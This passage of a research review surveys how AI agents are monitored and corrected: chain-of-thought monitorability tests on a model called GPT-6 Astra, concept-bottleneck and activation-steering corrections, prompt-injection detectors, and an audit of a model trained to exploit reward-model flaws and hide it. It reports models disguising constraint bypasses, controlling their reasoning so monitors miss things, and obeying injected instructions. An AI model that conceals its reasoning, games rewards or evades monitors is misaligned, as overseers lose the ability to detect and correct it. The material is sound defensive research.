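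In two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Chen and colleagues found the same failure with hints. Oddly, Astra's final answers on the health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an overseer can't assume that the thinking text is always more revealing than the final answer.

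Astra's wording was a smaller problem. In coding tasks that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. It also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when instructed to. Forkast puts its success rate at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. A model with this ability could leave out whatever a monitor looks for, though the test doesn't show that it would do so without being instructed to.

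The cause is uncertain. Forkast connects the less legible reasoning with Astra's looped design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that statement does not cover the reasoning's shorter length. The control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI also found that it rose together with the ability to work without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

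This last finding weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text. If a model can work out more before it writes anything, fewer tasks require written reasoning. Harmful plans that a monitor could once have read in the model's text may then become short enough for the model to form without writing them down.

OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean fewer violations, less evidence for a monitor to find, or both. Tests that check an agent's actions against a known correct outcome are more informative because they don't depend on what the agent writes.

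OpenAI says that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many forms of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond an unstated limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is studying whether future training runs can reverse the decline and whether activation monitoring could make up for some of the loss.

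### Training the channel that an overseer reads

OpenAI's practice is not to show the chain of thought to the automated graders that assign reward, because penalising bad thoughts can hide them. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's chain of thought was under no significant direct pressure of this kind. If so, it became less readable even though OpenAI avoided the best-known cause, so keeping graders away from the reasoning is not enough to keep it readable.

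This advice appears to conflict with much of the work on readable agents, which trains what an overseer reads. Whether it does conflict depends on what the training rewards.

| Method | What the training rewards | Main risk to the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Concept values that match the labels | Scores carry extra information |
| Thought Cloning | Thoughts that match the demonstrator's | The agent copies misleading thoughts |
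| Observer role | Predictions that match measured behaviour | The agent and observer share parameters |
| Counterfactual reflection training | Answers that apply good principles | Reassuring concepts become less informative |
| Natural language autoencoder | Explanations that help rebuild the activation | Explanations include false details |

Rewarding a readout for accuracy affects it differently from rewarding it for acceptable content. The observer loses reward when its prediction about the assistant is wrong, whether the behaviour it predicts is good or bad. A grader that penalises hostile thoughts gives the same reward to an agent that has no such thoughts and one that has them but doesn't write them down. Accuracy is harder to reward because someone has to know the right answer, and although researchers can measure how often an assistant cheats, they can't look up what it believed.

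Counterfactual reflection training is a difficult case because the answers it trains the model to give express good principles whether or not those principles were guiding the model at the time. In one test, removing the new concepts brought back most of the dishonesty. Results like this help to show that the training changed more than the model's vocabulary.

The natural language autoencoder avoids this problem because its training changes the reader and not the agent, so the agent doesn't learn to produce activations that get favourable explanations. This protection disappears if a developer starts rewarding the agent for explanations that look harmless, because the reward encourages the agent to change whatever the autoencoder detects. A developer who uses one readout in training could keep a second one only for checking. If the first readout starts to look more harmless while the second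 still shows signs of deception, she has reason to suspect that the agent has learned to change what the first one detects.

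## Whether correcting a concept corrects the agent

Even if a concept helps drive an agent's behaviour, correcting the concept can be a poor way to change that behaviour. The correction may be too weak, later layers may undo it, or the model may be using more information than the concept's name suggests. Researchers have tested corrections most thoroughly on image classifiers, where they know the right value of every concept and each correction affects a single answer.

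### Correcting an image classifier

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked with a bottleneck that identifies 200 species of bird from photographs. It has 112 concepts, such as wing colour, in 28 groups. Without corrections, the model identified about 68% of the photographs correctly. Each correction replaced the model's values for one group with the true ones, and reaching 90% took an average of 13 corrections per photograph.

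A common rule for ordering corrections is to start with the concept whose value is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Singhi and colleagues found that this worked significantly better than a random order. However, the rule leaves until last any concept that the model has confidently got wrong.

In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting one concept doesn't change the others. If an expert confirms that a bird has white wings, the value for "white belly" stays the same, even though the two often go together. Singhi and colleagues added a step called concept realignment, in which a small network re-estimates the remaining concepts from the partly corrected list and keeps the expert's values fixed. The new estimates also determine which concept the expert should check next. With realignment, the bird model reached 93.9%, its accuracy with every concept corrected, after about 16 corrections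 instead of 24. A model that identifies animals needed 12 corrections instead of 19 to reach 98%.

These experiments used the dataset's own labels in place of a real expert, so every correction was right. Realignment also relies on concepts occurring together as they did in training. If an overseer told the storage agent that a folder was a backup, a realignment network would probably also raise the agent's value for "needed". That would usually help, but it would be wrong for expired backups that the company wants to delete.

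### Making an ordinary model correctable

Most models have no concept layer to correct. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, edit the activations of ordinary classifiers instead:

1. They train a probe to predict the concepts from the activation at one layer.
2. They search for a new activation that matches the expert's concept values, according to the probe, while staying close to the original.
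3. They run the remaining layers on the new activation.

If *z* is the original activation, the second step finds the *z*′ that minimises:

λ × concept error(*z*′) + distance(*z*, *z*′)

The concept error measures how far the probe's reading of *z*′ is from the expert's values. A larger λ makes the edit follow those values more closely but also makes the edit larger. To measure whether such edits help, the researchers use intervenability, which is the average prediction error before correction minus the average after it. If the error falls from 0.9 to 0.4, intervenability is 0.5. A negative value means that corrections make predictions worse.

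Edits of this kind improved an ordinary animal classifier but did not improve chest X-ray classifiers. The X-ray models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and the concepts were specific findings such as a fracture. A full set of correct findings nearly determines the answer, so it is striking that the edits didn't help. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the models may not have relied strongly on those findings.

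They then trained the layers after the edit to give the right answer from a corrected activation. After this fine-tuning, corrections helped the X-ray models more than they helped a concept bottleneck trained for the same task. Fine-tuning didn't reduce accuracy before correction. On one of the two X-ray datasets, the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the bottleneck. In a test on artificial data, fine-tuning made a difference with as few as 50 concept-labeled examples.

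A developer can therefore fine-tune a model to respond to corrections without building it around concepts. Because fine-tuning changes the model, its response shows that it has learned to use the findings, but doesn't show how the original model reached its answers.

### When the right value makes the answer worse

*Measuring What Matters* tests corrections on invented tasks, which let the researchers control the concepts and who labels them. In the main task, a model must distinguish two kinds of fictional robot by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that sorts the robots, so they know which parts matter.

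They trained bottlenecks on five sets of concepts, then corrected the concepts each model predicted with low confidence. The corrections came from the true labels, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, or a language model given the image. The table shows how often the bottleneck sorted the robots correctly. The last three rows use a variant designed for concepts without human labels.

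| Source of the concepts | No correction | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sorting rule itself | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| A list people might draw up from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list with labels from an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| A language model's list | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image model | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

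An ordinary network with no concepts scored 88%. With the right concepts and true corrections, the bottleneck scored about 4 points higher. In the second row, it scored lower than the ordinary network even after correction, because 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was missing from the training sample and no concept on the list described it. An overseer therefore had no concept to correct for that foot. With every listed concept corrected, the model sorted 77% of the robots with that foot correctly and 92% of the others.

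In the last three rows, replacing the models' concept scores with the true values lowered accuracy. To find out why, the researchers instead rounded the models' own scores to yes or no. This didn't change the models' judgment of any concept, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on leakage, the extra information in the exact scores, which any correction removes.

The storage agent from the earlier leakage example could fail in the same way. It was right to delete last year's backup, and did so because the folder scored only 0.62 on "backup". If an overseer agrees that the folder is a backup and changes the score to 1, the agent wrongly keeps it, even though her correction is true and matches the agent's own classification.

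The results also depend on who or what makes the corrections. In the first row, a single correction from the simulated expert raised accuracy to 88.6%, but correcting every uncertain concept brought it back down to 86.0% because the expert also made mistakes. The language model answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, as did the expert, but it recovered only 11% of the gain that perfect corrections would bring, compared with 42% for the expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness if it struggles with the same cases as the model it corrects.

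Developers can also disconnect a concept by accident. The researchers imposed a plausible constraint that the weight on the knees concept could not be negative. The true sorting rule gives that concept a negative weight, so the constraint pushed the weight to zero. Accuracy before correction rose because the model no longer used a concept it could hardly detect. But correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. A developer who checked only the uncorrected accuracy would have preferred the model that was harder to correct.

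A second task shows that correcting concepts doesn't fix a faulty rule for combining them. The models had to check Sudoku boards against 27 constraints, one for each row, column and block, and hand over any board they couldn't classify with enough confidence. After a person had verified all 27 constraints, three of the four designs still left 38% to 49% of those boards unclassified. A board is invalid if it breaks even one constraint, but these models' confidence remained too low when a board broke only a few.

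Software for controlling agents can have the same structure. *Measuring What Matters* points to systems in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. Someone who corrects one of those answers is editing a concept bottleneck, and the rule has to respond sensibly to the correction.

### Four attempts to correct a medical assistant

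In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct language models that produce free-text medical advice. They tested the models on detecting hazards in 400 short cases and recommending what to do about them. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases, of which 132 described hazards such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, a US public insurance programme, and 12 of these contained hazards. Three doctors decided the correct labels.

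Steerling-8B, the language model with a built-in concept layer, caught 51 of the 144 hazards, or 35%. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, caught 65, or 45%. But a probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model knew about many dangers it failed to report, and they tried to turn that knowledge into better answers in four ways:

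- **Concept editing.** In Steerling, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and overrode their values at every token.
- **Sparse-feature steering.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Qwen and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the cases Qwen had caught.
- **Activation patching.** They used the logit lens to find the layer where caught and missed hazards differed most, and added the average difference between the two groups to the activation there.
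- **Vector steering.** They did the same at the layer where the probe worked best, and tried greater strengths.

The table counts the hazards a model first missed and then caught, and those it first caught and then missed. For Steerling, it covers only the doctor's cases.

| Edit | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
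| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing Steerling's concepts did more harm than good, and its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of editing random concepts. Oddly, of the fixed levels the researchers tried, the one they rate best switched the hazard concepts off. Steering Qwen's sparse features changed none of its outputs, although 3,695 of the features were significantly associated with hazards. Only strong patching and strong vector steering clearly succeeded, and the vector steering still left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

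### What the medical results can support

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the information encoded in Qwen and its output. They subtract a detection rate of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, but these measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large by that measure. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly at its best layer, while Qwen's written answers classified 70% correctly.

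It is less clear that the probe detected knowledge of danger. Two thirds of the doctor's invented cases were hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages, so a probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, where activations reflect little more than which words are present. Much of what it detected may have been vocabulary and style rather than a judgement the model had made about the patient. A test on the doctor's cases alone would help settle this.

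Another problem is that the scoring software searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it didn't count advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of its 79 recorded misses were actually detections. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the results, because they scored the answers the same way before and after each edit. But they also built the steering vector from the difference between "caught" and "missed" cases. If many of those cases differed only in wording, the vector may have changed Qwen's phrasing more than its assessment of the hazard.

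The success of strong steering is uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers appear to have tested the vector on the same cases they built it from. They ran out of computing time before comparing it with a random vector at strength 10, although at strength 5 it did much better than a random one. They also don't report its effect on the 256 harmless cases. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would fix many misses and break few detections, but would be useless for triage.

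Steerling was a poor subject for this experiment because it could barely tell hazards from harmless cases. Before any edit, it caught 35% of the hazards and raised an alarm on 30% of the harmless cases. After the random edits, it caught 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught. These rates are so close that the edited answers look almost unrelated to the original ones. Steerling's original answers involved random sampling, so a second run without any edit would have shown how many changes were due to chance.

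Basu and colleagues also describe Steerling differently from its developer. They say its 33,732 named concepts come from a curated medical atlas, but Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, say the concepts come from tags on general training text. Basu and colleagues' account of the edit also leaves out the model's unnamed concepts and remainder. They overrode values only in the concept layer, whereas the developer's method for strengthening a concept acts on several earlier layers. Their experiment shows that this override failed on this task, but it is weak evidence about the developer's method, which still lacks an independent test of this kind.

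The sparse-feature result is also hard to interpret. No dictionary was available for Qwen 2.5 7B, so Basu and colleagues trained one on about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases. It used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is far from sparse. The edit changed no answers, and they think this is because later layers compensated for it. It could also mean that the edit never reached the model, since replacing the real activation with an imperfect dictionary's reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers.

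The safest conclusion is that a high probe score doesn't guarantee a way to correct the model. This was already evident with the X-ray classifiers, in a simpler setting. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe separately to flag doubtful cases for a person, which wouldn't require a successful edit.

### A reminder against a steering vector

Agents are harder to correct than classifiers because the edit has to change an action without disrupting the rest of the task. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. The paper's monitor tracks how far an agent's activations have moved in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. When the total crosses a threshold, the software adds a written reminder to the agent's context, which quotes the passage that caused the largest shift and tells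 the agent not to act on it. The other method pushes the activations back along the same direction.

The comparison used 111 runs in which one of three Qwen3 models had obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The researchers returned to the point just before the harmful action, intervened and let the agent continue. An intervention succeeded only if the agent no longer took the attacker's action and still pursued the user's task. The reminder succeeded in 52% of cases for Qwen3-14B, 47% for Qwen3-32B and 20% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

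The researchers tested direct steering on Qwen3-14B only. At each token, the software computes:

new activation = *z* − α × (*z* · *u* − μ) × *u*

*z* is the activation, *u* is the direction, *z* · *u* is how far the activation lies along that direction, and μ is the average of that value for harmless text. If *z* · *u* is 10 and μ is 2, the edit moves *z* · *u* to 2 when α = 1 and overshoots to −6 when α = 2.

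Steering rarely worked without the overshoot. In 37 runs, its success rate reached 68% at a layer halfway through the model with α = 2, but never exceeded 16% with α at 1 or below. With α = 2, it averaged 43% across the middle layers and 5% elsewhere. Edits near the end of the model moved the activations furthest along the direction but had almost no effect, presumably because earlier layers had already determined the action.

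Steering beat the reminder, 68% to 52%, but only at the best of 18 combinations of layer and strength. In a sample of 37, that difference is about six runs. An earlier sweep of six runs peaked at the same setting, so the peak is probably real. But there is no established way to find the best setting for a new model, so a company would have to search for it using examples of its own agent misbehaving.

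Part of the difficulty may be that the direction tracks inserted instructions in general rather than harm. In a separate check, it flagged 100% of malicious instructions and 98% of harmless ones inserted in the same way. Pushing against it therefore mostly suppresses the sense that someone has inserted an instruction. That is useful here, but it could also make an agent ignore a legitimate instruction that arrives in an unusual place.

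Wang and colleagues also tried steering indirectly, by appending eight artificial token vectors optimised to push the activations along the direction. This succeeded in at most 10% of cases when the direction came from other kinds of task. On the two larger models, vectors optimised for a random direction did as well or better. As in the Steerling experiment, the random control showed that the named target had little to do with the effect.

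The reminder stays in the transcript, so a reviewer can see what the software told the agent and why, whereas an edited activation does not appear there. The reminder also does little damage after a false alarm. In 32 harmless situations, Qwen3-14B still made a tool call every time after a reminder, and in 94% of them it called the same function as before.

But the reminder can backfire on small models. In a test of data-stealing attacks, it raised the attackers' success rate against Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, though with only 15 runs. The reminder quotes the malicious instruction, and a weaker model may treat the quotation as its latest order. Replacing the suspicious passage with a note that the software has withheld it kept the attackers' success rate at 9% or below in every test, including those where the reminder had backfired. However, agents usually completed fewer legitimate tasks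 when the passage was withheld. Wang and colleagues recommend testing the reminder on known attacks before deployment and withholding the passage if the reminder makes the attacks more successful.

In another test, users split a harmful job into requests that each looked acceptable. The monitor flagged every attack, but the agents still went along with 25% of them despite the reminder, down from 84% without it.

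### Which edits have worked

Concept edits have been most reliable in models that learned to depend on the edited value. The bird classifier based its decision only on its concept values, and the X-ray models responded to edits only after training that rewarded them for using corrected activations. Edits to models without such training have been less predictable. Concept swaps with the Jacobian lens and rewritten autoencoder explanations often failed, even on short tasks where the researchers knew which concept to change.

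The agent also has to be able to act well on the corrected concept. The Pong agent couldn't do this until the researchers retrained it. If an agent already knows how to move a folder to cheaper storage, the correction only has to lead it to use that skill.

So far, correcting agents with words has been more practical than editing their internal concepts. Hu and Clune's agent acted well on corrected thoughts, though it received one at every step. A written reminder stays in the agent's context for the rest of the run, and today's agents are trained extensively to follow text. None of these studies shows a capable agent completing a long task correctly after a person edited a named concept inside it.

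The storage agent's overseer would do best to block the deletion and write that the folder holds the only backups. Before relying on any edit to the agent's activations, the company should replay past mistakes with the edit, with an equally large random edit, and with no edit. It should also try the edit on harmless clean-ups, because an agent that no longer deletes anything would pass a test of mistakes alone.

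## What each kind of monitoring catches and misses

An overseer can correct an agent only if something first alerts her to the problem. Detection rates from separate studies don't show which monitor is most likely to alert her, because one study's cases may be much easier than another's. A fair comparison requires testing the monitors on the same cases.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

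*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, December 2025) introduced the three families of tests that OpenAI later used on GPT-6 Astra. In each test, a separate model reads the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and predicts something about the tested model's behaviour.

Intervention tests run each question with and without a change to the input, such as an added hint, to measure the effect of the change. The monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the model. Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor has to recognise the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to judge whether the answer has a certain property, such as being harmful.

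*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the main measure, the g-mean:

g-mean = √(detection rate × share of harmless cases cleared)

A monitor that detects 90% of bad cases but clears only 40% of harmless ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0. Intervention tests adjust this score for how much the intervention affected the model, and process tests use only the detection rate.

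OpenAI claims that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It compares the two approaches on Ouro, a family of looped models, and finds that monitors limited to the actions scored much lower than monitors that read the reasoning.

Unlike the g-mean, the score in that study doesn't penalise false alarms. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks without a hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 successes, or 75%. If the monitor attributes 60% of the successes to the hint, it scores 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The score is capped at 1, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get a perfect score.

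An intervention test also favours monitors that read the agent's reasoning, because the monitor has to identify what influenced an action, and the action alone seldom shows that. If the question were whether the storage agent is about to delete a folder, its command would be better evidence than its reasoning. The comparison supports reading an agent's reasoning to learn why it acts, but not as a replacement for checking its commands.

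Results for newer models vary. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's released tests to DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion relative of Google's Gemma, and found it about as monitorable as Gemma, although it wrote less reasoning. This is mildly surprising because Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. GPT-6 Astra also wrote less than its predecessor, and it was less monitorable. However, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in the one outcome-property test OpenAI has released, so the result doesn't show whether a monitor would recognise its misbehaviour.

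Developers can't infer a model's monitorability from how well it controls its reasoning on request. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models, and their relationship depended on both the instruction and the test.

### When access to the model's internals helps

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares several monitors on the same Qwen transcripts. The observer, which shares the assistant's parameters, performed best on average. Its lead was largest on sycophancy and on answers swayed by the model's own values. It did about as well as the best alternative on false claims of being human or having run code, and slightly worse on lies under pressure.

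This may be because a sycophantic answer can look like an ordinary opinion, while a false claim of having run code appears in the transcript. If so, access to a model's internals would help most when the transcript contains little evidence. But access alone is not enough, since the activation oracle also had it and did worse on average than a stronger model that read only the transcript.

The Qwen transcripts contained no written reasoning, because the researchers switched it off to make monitoring harder. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the observer would beat a chain-of-thought monitor.

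### Searching for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested monitoring tools on a harder task, finding out why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training. It was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

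An investigating agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the target and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws. Listing odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, did not count.

Anthropic reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder but no training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of investigations. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, then found an explanation that described the habit as a known reward-model bias.

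The autoencoder mainly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found, and it made no difference when they could search only the early training text, since a search for "reward model" quickly led them to the invented documents. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those limited to the early text, and spent most of their effort on the later stages.

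When audits succeed only 12% to 15% of the time, an audit that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an overseer believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive like this one. If an audit finds such motives 15% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, finding nothing should lower her estimate only to about 8.6%.

Repeating the audit could help. Ten independent audits would find the motive at least once 72% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% for an auditor with a success rate below 3%. But audits of the same model may fail for the same reason, and someone would have to recognise the correct report among several wrong ones. The benchmark's only target is misaligned, so it doesn't show how often an agent would wrongly flag an aligned model.

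The conditions also favoured the autoencoder. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it also helped the autoencoder.

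### Rules made from named detectors

A probe trained on a broad category such as hate speech may also flag harmless discussions of ethnic culture. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains detectors for narrower concepts and uses rules to combine them. Its 23 concepts include threatening someone, posing as a human, taxation and payment tools. As the model generates text, a small network uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that each concept is present.

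To train this network, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts for each concept. They then told the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded its activations. This worked better than having the model just read the texts.

The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or following malicious links, is:

refuse if creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

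The rule for detecting impersonation of a tax authority requires two concepts, threat and taxation. When a rule raises an alarm, the overseer can see which concepts triggered it and at which words. She can change the rule without retraining anything, as long as the concepts she needs already have detectors.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse and, for each kind, 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. The table shows averages for the model Mistral-7B. The detection rates are estimates from the study's balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases cleared.

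| Monitor | What it reads | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Activations, through named concepts and rules | 92% | Under 1% |
| One classifier per kind of misuse | Activations | 91% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Text | 89% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Text | 38% | 0% |

Using named concepts hardly raised the detection rate over the plain activation classifier, but it greatly reduced false alarms. On phishing, the plain classifier flagged 35% of harmless conversations, while GAVEL flagged almost none.

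The comparison with Llama Guard is less certain. For conversations that reinforce delusions, the study reports that Llama Guard has an AUROC of 0.62 and a balanced accuracy of 0.86 with 1% false positives, but no single set of scores can produce all three figures. The test may also have been easier for GAVEL because GPT-4.1 wrote both GAVEL's training texts and the test conversations.

GAVEL's low false-positive rate did not hold for all ordinary conversations. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an assistant, and 0.8% from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues.

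The best argument for using activations comes from attempts to evade the monitor. GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plain conversations when its prompt described exactly what to look for. When the researchers padded the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 detected only 12% of the conversations that reinforced delusions and 15% of those with election propaganda. GAVEL still detected more than 85% in every category. In another test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. GAVEL detected 73% of these cases, and GPT-4 detected 24%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might do better.

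For the storage agent, a company could write the rule "deleting AND backup". But GAVEL's rules combined concepts from anywhere in a conversation, so over a long run this rule would raise an alarm if the agent deleted a temporary file and mentioned a backup an hour later. The concept "backup" would also be as ambiguous as it is in a word list. The tests covered conversations, not agents using tools, so they don't show how often such mistakes would happen.

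### Detecting requests that break an agent's own rules

Some agents have narrow jobs, such as answering questions about recipes. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text meant to override such limits. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a "policy violation" concept that may remain active even when the attack succeeds. In one example, an agent answers a forbidden question about recycling while saying that the subject is outside its role.

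To find the concept, they give the agent 30 pairs of requests, each with one permitted request, such as how to make a cake, and one forbidden request. At each layer, they subtract the average activation for permitted requests from the average for forbidden ones. If *v* is the result and *h* is the activation at the end of a new request, the score is:

score = (*h* · *v*) ÷ ‖*v*‖

This score measures how far *h* lies in the direction of *v*. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that best separate the two groups and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. It needs no attack examples and takes about 0.11 seconds per request.

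On a recipe agent built with three open models, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of attacks of any type and flagged 0.34% to 2.68% of permitted requests. Prompt-Guard-2, a text detector from Meta, flagged no permitted requests but missed 91% to 99% of attacks based on the claim that the agent's task was complete.

Some of this advantage comes from the 30 examples PVDetector had of what this agent may and may not answer, whereas Prompt-Guard-2 checks for general signs of an attack. The forbidden questions also came from general datasets, so a text classifier that recognised questions about recipes might have done well.

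A second agent monitors a factory line and may read data but not change it. It provides a better test because its permitted and forbidden requests concern the same subject. PVDetector missed none of the attacks and flagged 3.67% of permitted requests. AttentionTracker, which also uses the model's internals, missed 79% of the attacks containing a claim that the task was complete.

The detector for "policy violation" may be responding to the agent's inclination to refuse. When Wang and colleagues decoded the direction into words, the list included "outside" and "irrelevant" but also "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". In the tests, they kept only permitted requests that the agent accepted and, for the recipe agent, only forbidden requests that it refused before an attack was added. A detector of the inclination to refuse would still be useful against attacks, but it wouldn't help with a violation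 that the agent fails to recognise.

The 3.67% rate also exceeds the intended 1% limit. Wang and colleagues set each threshold with 100 harmless requests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that a developer needs at least 299 independent harmless requests to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1%. The direction also doesn't always transfer between agents. The Llama version of the recipe agent's detector missed 27% of one type of attack when it used a direction from a travel agent.

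### The five signals compared

| Signal | When the warning arrives | What the person sees | Access needed | Cost | Main blind spot | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | Before a command if the software holds it, otherwise afterwards | Commands, files and replies | Logs and control of the tools | Low for fixed rules, higher for a model that reviews them | The reason for an action, and harm spread over many steps | The command or the agent's permissions |
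| Written reasoning | Often before the action | Plans and reasons | The full chain of thought | Another model has to read it | Influences the agent doesn't write down | A premise or instruction |
| Built-in concepts | Before each move or word | Named values and their effects | A model built with a concept layer | High to build, low to read | Missing concepts and leakage | A concept's value or the rule that uses it |
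| Decoded concepts | During the run for word lists, usually afterwards for sentences | Words or sentences | Activations | Low for word lists, high for sentences | False details, and behaviour that bypasses the readout | A concept's pattern or an explanation |
| Raw-activation probes | At any token | A score | Activations and labelled examples | Very low once trained | Risks nobody trained a probe to detect | The alarm threshold, or activations through steering |

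How early a warning comes depends on both the signal and the software that runs the agent's commands. An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan many steps ahead, whereas a command reveals only the next step. A probe can score every token, but its warning is useless if the software runs the command before anyone responds.

To monitor written reasoning, the overseer needs to see the chain of thought, because the final answer often omits what influenced it. Adding a correction to the agent's context doesn't require access to activations, so a company can do this with a model it rents.

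Reading built-in concepts takes little extra compute because the model already computes them as it runs. Their row has the weakest comparative evidence because the studies behind it did not compare concept layers with the other signals as monitors of the same agent.

Decoded concepts have two costs because two tools produce them. The Jacobian lens produces word lists, and natural language autoencoders produce sentences. Well-practised behaviour is the most likely to bypass either readout.

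A probe's score is not necessarily a probability. A probe that detects a problem well also may not provide a way to correct it, as in the medical triage experiment. PVDetector and GAVEL need much the same access as a probe and miss much the same things, but GAVEL also lets the overseer correct the rule behind a false alarm.

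## Deciding who watches, when to step in and how

A monitor only helps if someone responds well to its alarms, and most tests of monitors don't cover the response. A company that runs agents has to decide who reads the alarms, which alarms justify an interruption, and what that person should do next. There is less evidence on these choices than on monitors, and much of it comes from software development.

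### How people oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers did most of their oversight before and after a run. Beforehand, they restricted what the agent could touch, wrote standing instructions and drafted a plan with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One developer had given up on redirecting agents and instead stopped the run, rewrote the prompt and started again.

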